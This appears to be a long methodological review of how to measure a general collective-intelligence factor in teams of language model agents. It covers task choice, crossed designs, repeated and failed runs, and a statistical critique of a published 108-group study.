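Researchers who study human groups have to work with whoever signs up. With language model agents, they can build any team and run it as often as their budget allows, so they can separate teamwork from members' ability more cleanly than the human studies did. They can also produce a strong collective intelligence factor by accident, because its strength depends largely on which teams they choose.

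### Which teams to compare

Mixing strong and weak models almost guarantees a large first factor, even if the agents never exchange a message. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, to the scores of single models on four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Four models are too few to establish a decline. But Krakauer rightly warns that a sample spanning several years inflates the correlations between benchmarks, because the early models do badly on every benchmark and the late models do well on every benchmark.

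Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, measured how release date affected the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicted and repeated the factor analysis, the first factor's share of the variance the benchmarks shared fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu reports that Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, made a similar adjustment for model size on an older leaderboard, and that the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Much of the general factor remained after both adjustments, so models of similar age or size still differ in general ability, and teams built on them will too.

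A factor that explains a modest share of the variance may still mostly reflect model size. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models a set of cognitive tasks, and the first component explained 39% of the variance, compared with the 75% that *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found across popular benchmarks. Yet the *CogBattery* component correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

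A sample that mixes teams built on different models can be useful. A company choosing among finished teams may only want to know which will do best on the next job, whatever the reason. But to claim that some teams work together better than others, researchers need to compare teams that use the same model.

Researchers must also decide what counts as a separate team. Running the same agents again under the same organisation gives a second measurement of one team, not a new team. Counting ten runs of each of ten teams as a hundred teams makes the sample look ten times larger than it is. A correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant with ten teams, but only 0.20 with a hundred. Unless the agents keep a memory between tasks, there is also no basis for pairing a particular run on one task with a particular run on another.

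Adding a discussion round or a sixth agent changes a team's organisation, but the new team may be almost a duplicate of the old one. Studies of single models face the same problem, because one model can appear on a leaderboard under several reasoning settings. Zhu kept these as separate rows and planned a robustness check with one row per model. *CogBattery* repeated its analysis on averages for 23 model families and retained two factors both times. A team study can likewise average near-duplicate teams into single rows and check whether the factor still appears.

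### Running every organisation with every model

In a crossed design, researchers repeatedly run every organisation with every model on every task. If all the teams that debated used one model and all the teams that voted used another, nobody could tell whether a difference in performance came from the organisation or the model.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested teams of one to five agents from each of three models on three coding tasks of twenty subtasks each. Every task had three versions, in which the subtasks were mostly independent, half chained together, or mostly dependent on one another. The researchers tested all 135 combinations of team size, model, task and version, both with subtasks assigned to agents in advance and with agents claiming subtasks for themselves. They ran each combination with preassigned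 subtasks five times.

The median speed was 1.36 times that of a single agent for teams with preassigned work and 0.88 times for self-organising teams. The design was crossed, so the researchers could check this difference within each model, and it held for all three. Extra agents saved the most time when the subtasks were independent and almost none when most of them depended on one another. However, the study measured speed, and two ways of organising teams at five team sizes give too few teams per model for a factor analysis.

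A crossed design lets researchers split each score into parts:

score = task mean + model + organisation + interactions + error.

The model term is the advantage a model gives its teams on every task, and the organisation term is the equivalent advantage from an organisation. Interaction terms cover advantages that depend on a combination. An organisation-by-task interaction, for example, may mean that voting helps on multiple-choice questions but not on planning. Error is the variation between a team's repeated attempts at the same task. Only terms that persist from one task to the next can make scores on different tasks correlate.

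Suppose, using invented figures, that the variances are 60 for the model, 5 for the organisation, 20 for the organisation-by-task interaction and 15 for error, with all other interactions zero. Each task then has a total variance of 100. Any two tasks share the 65 that comes from model and organisation, so they correlate at 0.65. Among teams built on one model, the model term drops out. Each task then has a variance of 40, of which any two tasks share 5, so the correlation is 0.125. With five tasks, the formula for the first factor's share gives the following results.

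| Teams in the analysis | Shared variance | Total variance | Correlation between tasks | First factor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, one run each | 65 | 100 | 0.65 | 72% |
| One model, one run each | 5 | 40 | 0.125 | 30% |
| All models, average of five runs | 65 | 88 | 0.74 | 79% |
| One model, average of five runs | 5 | 28 | 0.18 | 34% |

If the five tasks were unrelated, the factor would explain 20% of the variance. In this example it explains 72%, far more than the 43% found in human groups in 2010, but the organisation supplies only 5 of the 65 units behind it. Any interpretation of the results from the 108 agent groups that Zhou and colleagues tested has to take this into account.

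Researchers can pool the models by subtracting each model's average on a task from its teams' scores on that task, then correlating what remains. They will still need many organisations, because detecting a correlation of 0.125 between two tasks with 80% power takes about 500 teams. Averaging over several pairs of tasks reduces that number, but a study with a handful of organisations per model can't show whether a factor exists within models.

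This correction may remove too much, because subtracting the whole model term discards any advantage a model has in working with others, such as asking questions or admitting mistakes, along with its individual ability. Researchers can avoid this by running each model alone on the same tasks and adjusting only for its solo performance.

Setting the other interactions to zero is also optimistic. If debate helps one model on every task and does nothing for another, a factor can appear only among the first model's teams, so researchers should analyze each model's teams separately before pooling the results.

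### What the classifications of tasks offer

One way to vary the tasks is to draw them from McGrath's four types, as Woolley and colleagues did. McGrath also placed the types on two axes, which, according to AcaWiki's *Typology of tasks*, run from cooperation to conflict and from mental to physical work. The physical end has little meaning for agents. For example, testers would learn nothing about a team of language models from the typing task in the first 2010 study.

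In 1972, the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified tasks by how team members' contributions combine into a result. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) applies his task types to agents.

| Type | What determines the group's result | Example for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | The sum of all contributions | Brainstorming, with duplicates removed |
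| Disjunctive | The best contribution, if the group recognises it | A mathematics problem |
| Conjunctive | The weakest contribution | A chain of software changes that one error breaks |
| Compensatory | The average of the members' estimates | A numerical forecast |
| Discretionary | Whatever rule the group chooses | A coordinator that decides whether to vote or delegate |

They point out that a task's type describes a rule for combining answers rather than a fixed property of a benchmark. In an agent team, that rule is part of how the team is organised, so a researcher who replaces a vote with an average changes both the task type and the team.

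Neither classification guarantees a representative set of tasks. *The Task Space* reports an experiment in which 1,231 people worked alone or in groups of three or six on 20 tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Groups did anywhere from three times worse to 60% better than the best of an equal number of people working alone, and beat that person in only 26% of conditions.

The researchers then tried to predict the groups' advantage on five tasks they had held back. Predictions from McGrath's categories were no better than predictions that ignored the task. Writing advertisements and constructing words both count as "generate" tasks, for example, but groups beat their best member only at constructing words, where anyone can check an answer. A model that used 24 rated features of each task, such as whether others would recognise a correct answer, did better, with a typical error of 0.28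 compared with 0.37 for McGrath's categories.

This experiment studied synergy among people, not a c factor among agents, and held out only five tasks for testing. It still suggests that researchers should choose tasks that vary across many measured features instead of taking one task from each category.

### Thirty agents on two types of task

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested whether team size affects performance differently on disjunctive and compensatory tasks. They used 13 open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, in teams of up to 30 agents. The agents answered independently in the first round. In each of two further rounds, they saw their teammates' previous answers and could revise their own. The researchers usually ran each configuration three times, and collected about 68 million agent responses in total.

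Five benchmarks served as disjunctive tasks, where the team's answer was the one its members gave most often. The table shows first-round averages over the 13 models.

| Benchmark | One agent correct | At least one of 30 correct | Change in the vote's accuracy from 2 to 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34.3% | 54.4% | +0.3 points |
| GSM-Hard (the same with larger numbers) | 18.0% | 28.9% | +1.0 points |
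| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 29.7% | 47.1% | +1.3 points |
| MMLU-Hard (general knowledge) | 52.4% | 67.7% | +0.8 points |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 83.1% | 88.4% | +0.8 points |

Larger teams were more likely to contain a correct answer but hardly more likely to choose it. All the agents in such a team sample from the same model, so the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, adding agents makes the team more likely to be wrong.

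The compensatory task consisted of 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The team's answer was the geometric mean of its members' estimates, which suits numbers that span many orders of magnitude. A single agent came within a factor of ten of the reference answer 31.6% of the time, and a team of 30 did so 33.4% of the time. Averaging cancels random errors, but about 87% of the squared error came from biases that every copy of a model shared. Some reference answers were implausible, and removing 144 suspect problems raised the scores without changing the pattern.

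Revision had a much larger effect. On GSM8K, teams of five went from 34.1% in the first round to 61.9% in the third. But the gain was almost the same with one teammate (26.5 points) as with 29 (26.6 points). The prompt had asked for an answer before the reasoning, so the second round was most models' first chance to reason before answering. The study had no condition in which an agent revised its answer without seeing others' answers. Improvement from an extra round can therefore be mistaken for a benefit of teamwork when it comes mostly from more time to reason.

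The type of task mattered more for mixed teams. A team of five models from different developers got 39.8% on the disjunctive benchmarks, 7.8 points above its average member but 2.5 points below its best. On the Fermi problems, the same team had an average error of 1.45 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.80 for its best member. The team thus showed strong synergy on the Fermi problems but only weak synergy on the benchmarks, so a battery made up entirely of either type of task would have given a misleading picture of it.

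If someone put all these teams into one factor analysis, the factor would mostly measure which model a team used. After the third round, the accuracy of five-agent teams ranged from 29% to 88% depending on the model, while going from 5 to 30 agents changed accuracy by between −3.0 and +1.8 points. The rows for 20, 25 and 30 agents would be nearly identical. Choosing a model and an organisation separately would not be enough either, because the gain from revision in teams of five ranged from 2.8 points for one model to 20.9 for another. All 13 models were small, and larger ones may gain different amounts from revision.

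### Tasks that no agent can finish alone

One agent can complete any problem in those benchmarks without help, so a team's score may reflect how good its models are rather than how well its members cooperate. To measure teamwork, a battery needs tasks on which members have to exchange something.

Hidden-profile tasks give team members different facts about a problem. As *Consilience* (2026) recounts, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the design in 1985. Every member gets the facts that favour a wrong answer, but each of the facts that together reveal the right answer goes to only one member. A 2012 meta-analysis found that human groups spend far more time on facts they all have than on facts only one member has, and that they solve such problems less often than groups with full information.

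Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted the design for agents in a benchmark called HiddenBench. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate. All of them know that West City has hotels with supplies and lies across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel, and that North Hill has only a school without privacy and a mudslide on its walking trails. Each agent also knows one thing that the others don't:

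- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A large fire is blocking the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. North Hill, which also has a driveway, is therefore the right choice. No single fact looks decisive, and the agents don't know that they have different information.

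The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 200 candidate tasks and tested each one on agents that had not yet talked to one another. They kept a task only if agents with all the facts chose correctly at least 80% of the time and those with only some of the facts did so at most 20% of the time. Of the 200 tasks, 57 passed. The researchers added eight more that they wrote or adapted from human studies, bringing the benchmark to 65 tasks.

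The condition with all the facts makes it possible to score cooperation separately from reasoning. A natural measure is the share of the gap that discussion closes:

(accuracy after discussion − accuracy before) / (accuracy with all facts − accuracy before).

People's accuracy on three of the tasks was 12.5% before discussion, 38.5% after it and 60.4% when they had all the facts from the start. Discussion therefore closed 54% of the gap between the first and last figures, and agents often close much less.

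This design has limits as a measure of general teamwork. GPT-4.1 wrote and screened most of the tasks, and other models' accuracy when given all the facts ranged from 43.5% to 98.1%, so researchers need to measure this accuracy for every model they test. If a team's organisation makes each agent disclose everything in its first message, the task becomes a test of individual reasoning. And if every task in a battery is a hidden profile, a common factor may reflect only a habit of sharing facts. A good battery would mix these tasks with others that require cooperation, such as dividing up work or checking one another's results.

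### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

A task can require cooperation and still fail to distinguish between teams. Suppose a task has 100 questions, and teams' true accuracies centre on 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Luck in the choice of questions adds an error of about 5 points, so roughly 80% of the variance in scores reflects real differences between teams. If the true accuracies instead cluster around 98% with a standard deviation of 1 point, the error is 1.4 points and only a third of the variance reflects real differences. Such unreliable scores will correlate only weakly with scores on other tasks. Krakauer describes the same problem for benchmarks that models have saturated as they improved.

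For the Superminds Test, Li and colleagues designed three levels of task for the agents on the social platform MoltBook, so that a failure at a higher level could be traced to a lower one.

At the top level, the researchers posted 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems. At least one comment contained the correct answer for 0.19% of them, and the discussion as a whole reached it for 0.14%. Two frontier models working alone scored 7.0% and 15.7%. The discussions scored lower mainly because 98.4% of the posts received no comments. On the 35 questions that received comments, at least one comment was correct for 11.4% and the discussion as a whole for 8.6%, while the single models scored 14.3% and 20.0%.

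The middle level used 103 school mathematics problems, with the necessary facts spread across comments by different accounts. Ninety-three of these posts received no replies from other agents. The other 10 received 12 attempted solutions, 11 of which were correct. At the lowest level, agents only had to continue a count in ones, twos or threes. Of 50 such posts, 35 received no replies. The other 15 received 17 replies, only 6 of which gave the correct next number.

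The order of the levels was useful because it showed that the agents who replied could usually combine facts. Silence is hard to interpret, though, because an agent may have seen a post and ignored it or never come across it. The same tasks would also make a poor battery for comparing communities of agents. If nearly every community scored close to zero, the scores would barely differ, and any differences would mostly reflect how often agents replied. Researchers can avoid this by trying each task on a few teams first and adjusting its difficulty until the scores spread out.

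### Repeated and failed runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same team can get different results on the same task. If each team does each task only once, researchers can't tell this random error from an organisation-by-task interaction. In the worked example, they would see 35 units of variance specific to a task and not know that 20 of them came from the interaction. Repeating runs separates the two, because only error varies between runs of the same team on the same task.

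Averaging over repeats also brings the correlation closer to its true value. With five runs per team, the correlation within one model rises from 0.125 to 0.18, and with unlimited runs it would reach 0.20. It would go no higher because the organisations in the example really do suit different tasks.

Failed runs are more dangerous because they can create a factor, just as human groups that make no effort can. Suppose that one in twenty of the organisations built on a single model writes messages so long that it hits the output limit and loses 20 points on every task. This adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 20², or 19 units, to the variance that the tasks share. The correlation between tasks within that model rises from 0.125 to 24/59, or 0.41. Testing every organisation with every model does not prevent this, because the organisation has the same fault whichever model it uses.

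Such faults are common even in careful studies. When Fortuna and Bertalanič checked their logs, they found that one model, working alone, had run out of space on 44% of the MATH-500 problems, 31% of GSM-Hard and 29% of MMLU-Hard. This would lower its scores on all three tasks and make them appear related. The program that read the answers also failed to recognise exponents written as superscripts, which affected 16% of one model's Fermi estimates but at most 1% of most other models'. They corrected the program and reread all the Fermi answers with it. They also excluded one set of runs whose outputs were 1.4 times as long as the rest and half as accurate.

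Factor analysis can account for some of these errors. Kearns notes that it has a separate error term for each benchmark, which can capture the effect of an odd prompt format, whereas principal component analysis assumes there are no such errors. But with either method, a fault that affects several tasks at once ends up in the common factor.

Researchers should not delete every failed run either, because some failures result from the way a team is organised. If that organisation sends the agents into an endless exchange, the failure should count against it. The researchers should run a team again when the failure came from a lost network connection. They therefore need to record why each run failed, decide before seeing the scores which failures to count, and report the factor both with and without those failures.

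## The general factor reported in groups of language model agents

Zhou and colleagues tested 108 groups of agents, nearly three times as many as in the first human study, and found a c factor that accounted for 66.3% of the variance in their scores, compared with 43% in the human groups of 2010. The paper prints each group's c score beside a drawing of its network, so readers can work out how much of the factor comes from the models and how much from the way they were connected. The calculations below that go beyond the paper's own results use these scores and the published statistics.

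### The groups and the tasks

The eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, a GLM model, InternLM 20B, Gemma 27B, and Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Groups had three, five or eight agents and worked for two or three rounds. In a complete network, every agent saw every other agent's previous answer. In a star network, one agent, the hub, saw all the others' answers, and the others saw only the hub's. The random networks were built in two standard ways, either by linking each pair of agents with a fixed probability or by rewiring some of the links in a regular pattern.

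Every group completed five benchmarks: multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, mathematics problems, chess (giving a legal move for a piece, based on the game so far), short programming problems, and writing sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts. For the first three, the group's answer was the one its members gave most often. For programming and writing, it was the answer whose wording overlapped most with the others, so an unusual answer had little chance of being chosen even if it was the best.

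The average correlation between tasks was 0.55. The second factor accounted for 18.7% of the variance. The published c scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, like IQ scores.

| Network | Members | Agents | Number of networks | Range of c scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Copies of one model | 3 | 8 | 53–117 |
| Complete | Copies of one model | 5 | 8 | 65–121 |
| Complete | Five different models | 5 | 3 | 97–116 |
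| Star | Five different models | 5 | 15 | 87–118 |
| Random | Five different models | 5 | 10 | 97–114 |
| Random | All eight models | 8 | 10 | 90–111 |

Every group of three consists of copies of one model, and every group of eight contains all the models in a random network, so size, membership and network vary together. Zhou and colleagues advise designers that adding agents brings little benefit, but only the first two rows allow a clean comparison of group sizes. In those rows, five copies of a model scored on average about 4 points higher than three copies, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation.

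### Does one factor fit the five tasks?

A first factor that explains 66.3% of the variance is about what an average correlation of 0.55 would produce, since (1 + 4 × 0.55) / 5 is 64%, and far more than random scores would give. The comparative fit index separately tests whether one factor is enough to explain the correlations. Zhou and colleagues report an index of 0.967, well above the usual minimum of 0.90. Recalculating it from the printed correlations gives about 0.93, which also passes.

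Their published chi-squared statistic, 30.6, is much less favourable. The one-factor model has 5 degrees of freedom because it uses five loadings to explain the ten correlations among five tasks. If the model were correct, the statistic would be near 5 and would exceed 11.1 only one time in twenty.

Large samples can make even a trivial misfit significant, so researchers often convert chi-squared into the root-mean-square error of approximation (RMSEA), which adjusts for sample size. Many treat values above 0.08 or 0.10 as a poor fit. The following sum is not in the paper:

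RMSEA = √[(χ² − *df*) / (*df* × (*N* − 1))] = √[(30.6 − 5) / (5 × 107)] = 0.22.

This index can be high by chance when a model has few degrees of freedom, but its 90% interval here is roughly 0.15 to 0.30, and even the lower end indicates a poor fit. The comparative fit index looks better because it measures improvement over a model in which no two tasks are related, and that model fits poorly when tasks correlate as strongly as these do.

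Much of the misfit probably comes from chess and writing, whose correlation of 0.09 is indistinguishable from zero. Under a one-factor model, at least one of these two tasks would need a loading of 0.30 or less, so it would correlate at 0.30 or less with every other task. The size of the second factor also suggests that one factor is not enough. If all ten correlations were 0.55, the second factor would account for 9% of the variance, half of what Zhou and colleagues found.

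They offer a plausible reason for the split. In their analysis, the members' own ability mattered more for chess, while the way the group worked together mattered more for writing. The five tasks clearly have a lot in common, but a single c score is a poor guide to choosing a team that must both play chess and write.

### Each network counts twice

The 108 groups are 54 networks, each counted once with two rounds and once with three. The extra round hardly changes the result. A network's two c scores correlate at about 0.99 and differ by 1.8 points on average, on a scale where the groups range from 53 to 121. If the researchers scored the same run after two rounds and again after three, both scores also include the same random variation from the first two rounds.

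Duplicates don't inflate the first factor's share of the variance, but they do overstate the number of independent groups. With 54 groups, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be statistically significant, compared with 0.19 for 108. The model would still fit poorly after this correction, because the same discrepancy in 54 groups would give a significant chi-squared value of 15.2 and an RMSEA of 0.20.

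The duplication is a bigger problem for the test of whether the results extend to new groups. Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical model on half of the groups, using features such as the members' ability and the shape of the network, and predicted the scores of the other half. The model explained over 80% of the variance in c, and over 60% on most of the individual tasks. They also report that the best group was usually among the top three predictions for c. But in a random split, about half of the groups in the second half would have a near-identical twin in the first. Unless the researchers kept each pair together, the model was trained on near-copies of many of the groups whose scores it predicted.

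### Members or process?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the collaboration process is the most important determinant of c, as Riedl and colleagues did for human groups. Their strongest predictor is a measure they call skill congruence, which is the correlation between each agent's ability and its number of links. It is high when the strongest models have the most links. (They also used the variance in the number of links as a stand-in for unequal speaking turns.)

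In a star, this measure has little to do with how agents work together. The hub has four links in a group of five, and every other agent has one. The correlation then simplifies to

skill congruence = (hub's ability − members' average ability) / (2 × standard deviation of members' abilities).

For a given set of members, the average and the standard deviation are fixed, so skill congruence is the hub's ability on another scale. If skill congruence predicts c, that means groups do better with an able hub.

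Skill congruence is undefined in a complete network, because all agents have the same number of links and a correlation requires both variables to vary. This affects 38 of the 108 groups, including all 32 that consist of copies of one model, in which ability doesn't vary either. The paper does not report what value the researchers used for these groups. The choice matters because the 38 groups have an average c of 91, while the other 70 average 105. If the researchers entered zero, for example, that value could distinguish a set of mostly weaker groups in their model, and skill congruence would then appear to explain a difference that has nothing to do with congruence.

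The printed scores allow a more direct comparison of members and process. Groups of copies of one model are 30% of the sample but contribute about 75% of the variance in c. Among the eight such groups with five copies and two rounds, c correlates at about 0.99 with the model's score when it works alone. Across all groups, the number of copies of each model in a group accounts for about 91% of the variance, and the way the members were connected accounts for the remaining 9%.

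Part of that imbalance comes from the sample. Zhou and colleagues included some very weak models, and they tested the single-model groups only in complete networks, where the connections could make no difference. Among the mixed-model groups, connections account for about half of the variance. The effect is clearest in the ten random networks that each contained the same eight models. Their c scores ranged from 90 to 108 after two rounds, and the networks ranked in nearly the same order after three (*r* = 0.96).

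The star networks also show an effect of organisation. Zhou and colleagues took three sets of five models and made each model the hub in turn. The table shows the scores after two rounds.

| Members | Lowest star | Complete network | Highest star | Five copies of the strongest member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, InternLM, Qwen 7B, Gemma, Qwen 32B | 87 | 97 | 108 | 114 |
| GLM, Qwen 7B, Gemma, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 32B | 97 | 108 | 111 | 114 |
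| GPT-3.5, Gemma, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 32B, Qwen 72B | 101 | 115 | 118 | 120 |

In the first set, changing the hub moved c by more than 20 points, well over a standard deviation. The best star also beat the complete network in all three sets, although it has fewer links and costs less to run. These results probably arise because every other agent in a star sees only the hub's answer, so a strong hub can persuade weaker members before the vote and a weak hub can mislead stronger ones. In a complete network, the strongest member's answer is one of several that each agent reads.

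Zhou and colleagues' advice to give the most links to the most capable agents is therefore sound for mixed teams of this kind. But the benefit comes from spreading the best member's answers, and no mixed group scored higher than five copies of its strongest member.

### Single models already have a general factor

In 2024, Ilić and Gignac hypothesised in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* that models' test scores would correlate positively, as people's do. As Krakauer recounts, they analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks, and one factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, nearly the same share as in the agent groups. They preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence, because the benchmarks mostly test acquired knowledge and they saw little evidence that the models could solve unfamiliar problems.

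A battery of five such benchmarks would have given about 70%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found a figure of 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. It used principal axis factoring, so the average correlation must have been close to 0.75, and five such benchmarks would give (1 + 4 × 0.75) / 5, or 80%. The factor in agent groups is thus somewhat weaker than the one in single models. This would be expected if a group's ability comes mostly from its members and the networks add some variation, though the models and benchmarks also differed between these studies.

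Krakauer found an even larger first component, accounting for 90% of the variance, in 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks. It fell to 77% after he removed the part of each score that the model's release date predicted. Nineteen models are too few for a precise estimate. The full table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks has scores in only 42% of its cells, so he describes most of his results as provisional.

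He also reports trade-offs between benchmarks, because seven of the ten correlations between them turned negative after he subtracted the first component, with an average of −0.24. Most of this results from the subtraction itself. When *k* benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, a model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, so the average correlation must be about −1 / (*k* − 1), or −0.25 for five benchmarks. Subtracting a general factor from team scores will produce the same artefact, which is not evidence that teams good at one task are bad at another.

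It is less certain what the single-model factor represents than that it exists. Kearns argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that it largely stands in for model size. Psychologists don't face this complication because people have no known design parameter comparable to model size. Kearns therefore built a statistical model that allows for measurement error and in which size influences a few abilities, which then influence benchmark scores. This approach removed the dominant factor and predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than a rival method that ignored measurement error. A team study could likewise include its members' ability in the analysis from the start as a known cause.

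### Predicting a task outside the battery

To test whether c predicts performance on a new task, Zhou and colleagues left out each of the five benchmarks in turn. They calculated c from the other four, trained a model to predict this value from each group's features, and compared the prediction with the group's score on the omitted benchmark. The correlations were above 0.6 for general knowledge, mathematics and programming, and lower but positive for chess and writing.

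The predicted c did better on every benchmark than a simple average of the group's four other scores. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that c captures something more general than an average. A more ordinary explanation is that the prediction draws on facts about the group's members and network, including how capable the models are, whereas the average uses only the group's four noisy scores. A forecast based on members' ability might therefore have done just as well, but the researchers did not test this.

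Zhou and colleagues also used predicted c to design better networks. They gave two existing design methods, GPTSwarm and G-Designer, a team of eight agents, one for each model. These methods normally search for the links between agents that give the best performance on the training tasks, so the resulting network may work well only on those tasks. The researchers added predicted c, multiplied by a weight, to the performance measure that the methods maximize. They then trained on four benchmarks and tested on the fifth.

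| Benchmark left out | GPTSwarm alone | With predicted c | G-Designer alone | With predicted c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Mathematics | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Chess | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Programming | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Writing | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

All ten scores improved, by 1.1% to 12.3% of their starting values. The average gain was 3.3 percentage points, or 2.6 without the 10-point gain in mathematics. The published comparison has no margins of error, and some of the gains are small enough to be luck. On the 164-problem programming benchmark, for example, 2 points is about three more correct programs. However, chance alone is unlikely to explain improvements in all ten scores.

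The result supports using predicted c to design groups. It is weaker evidence for a collective ability, because predicted c rises when the strongest models have the most links. Selecting networks for this pattern alone might have produced the same gains, and it would not have required testing 108 groups.

### Predicting more than the members' ability does

One reason to expect a team factor to predict more than individual scores do is that it takes many more evaluations to measure. Testing eight models alone on five benchmarks takes 40 evaluations, while testing 108 groups takes 540, each with several agents and rounds. If the individual evaluations predict a new team's performance as well as the group evaluations do, the c score is unnecessary. The dispute over IQ in human groups was about the same issue, but it is more pressing for agents because the general factor in single models is so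 large.

A fair test would use a task outside the battery and fit a regression such as

team's score on the new task = *a* + *b*₁ × members' own scores on that task + *b*₂ × team's c + error.

The factor adds information beyond members' scores if *b*₂ is clearly above zero and including c improves predictions for teams not used to fit the equation. The members' scores should include at least the average and the best score, and for a star team, the hub's score as well.

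A rough measure of members' ability isn't enough to test whether c predicts a team's performance beyond that ability. Suppose that members' true ability correlates at 0.8 with a control benchmark, the team's c and the team's score on a new task, and that nothing else connects them. The c score and the new task score then correlate at 0.64. Controlling for the benchmark reduces this to 0.39, which would be statistically significant in a study of 54 teams even though c contains no information beyond ability. Measuring members several times on the new task itself greatly reduces this error.

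No published study appears to have run such a test on teams of agents, although some have run related ones. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested single models and found that one creativity factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance in 83 models' scores across six domains. The factor remained when the researchers controlled for fluid reasoning, when they dropped a domain, and when they used random subsets of 60 models. Fluid reasoning is only one part of a model's general ability, so this is a weaker control than a team factor needs, but Zhou and colleagues did not report even this control for their team factor.

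Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) ran the closest test on teams, reported in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They had 41 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, play six games that economists use to study cooperation. In the weakest-link game, ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10, and each receives twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus their own. If all choose 10, everyone gains 10. If one player chooses 0, those who chose 10 lose 10. A model therefore does well only if all its copies risk choosing a high effort.

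The same models then worked as teams of specialised agents that analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. The data were synthetic, so the researchers knew the right answers. Models that made more effort in the weakest-link game wrote more accurate reports, and the links between behaviour in the games and the reports held after the researchers controlled for other factors. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a cooperative disposition is distinct from general ability. The games also used a median of 38 times fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) than the team tasks.

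This is good evidence that something other than benchmark scores helps to predict how a model's teams perform, but it's less clear how much of that is separate from ability. The largest models had over a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, and size was the strongest predictor of cooperation apart from which game was played, so any ability that the controls missed could explain part of the result. The study also compares models rather than organisations, so it can't test for a factor among teams of the same models.

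Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, separated ability from teamwork more directly, and with much newer models. They put each of 19 models in a small team with a scripted teammate who causes trouble, for instance by pressing for an unsafe shortcut or withholding an important fact. A task counts towards a model's score only if the model can solve it alone when it has all the facts. Every model scored 20 to 47 points lower with a difficult teammate than with a helpful one.

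General capability still predicted much of the score, but models with nearly the same capability differed by up to 11 points. The filter can't remove ability entirely. A model that only just solves a problem alone may fail in a team because the conversation is longer and more confusing, and handling that is arguably a matter of ability too. Filtering also gives each model its own set of tasks, though Wu and colleagues found that the ranking changed little when they estimated scores on a common set.

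Their results suggest that being a good teammate isn't a single skill either. Across the 19 models, scores for sharing information and taking initiative correlate at 0.87, but scores for sharing information and handling conflict correlate at −0.37. With so few models, the negative correlation could be chance, but it doesn't suggest a common factor. Nemotron 3 Ultra scored best at handling conflict and was among the worst at nearly everything else. The scoring may contribute to this, because a model gets half marks for holding firm even when it fails to reach the best agreement.

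Researchers could start on the missing test without running new teams, because Zhou and colleagues released the data behind their c scores. The 38 networks with different models fall into eight sets, and the networks within each set have the same members. Subtracting each set's average on each task removes the effect of the members' ability, so any remaining correlation between tasks must come from the networks or from chance. This would leave about 30 independent comparisons, so a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.35 to be statistically significant. If most of the correlations were near zero, the 20-point differences between hubs would still be real, but each network would be good at particular tasks rather than in general.

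## Comparing a team with its members at equal cost

To find out whether a team was worth assembling, a designer has to compare it with its members working separately, because a c factor only ranks teams against one another. The result depends heavily on what the members are allowed to do on their own, since a team usually uses far more text than one agent, and language models often improve simply by answering again or thinking for longer.

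### What beating each baseline shows

The average member is the easiest baseline to beat. A team that beats it is better than a member picked at random, but perhaps only because its weaker members copied the strongest. Beating the best member is harder, and gives a designer a reason to use the team instead of that member alone.

To find out why teams fall short of their best member, Pappu and colleagues told some teams which member was the expert. Those teams still did worse than the expert, so the main problem was using expertise rather than recognising it. Members tended to compromise between expert and inexpert opinions, which also limited the damage when the researchers told one member to sabotage the team.

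Neither baseline accounts for how many tokens the team uses. A majority vote among independent agents does, if the agents together use as many tokens as the team. If the team beats that vote, this shows that exchanging messages helped more than collecting extra answers would have. Another baseline gives the team's whole token budget to one agent, which tests whether longer reasoning would have worked as well.

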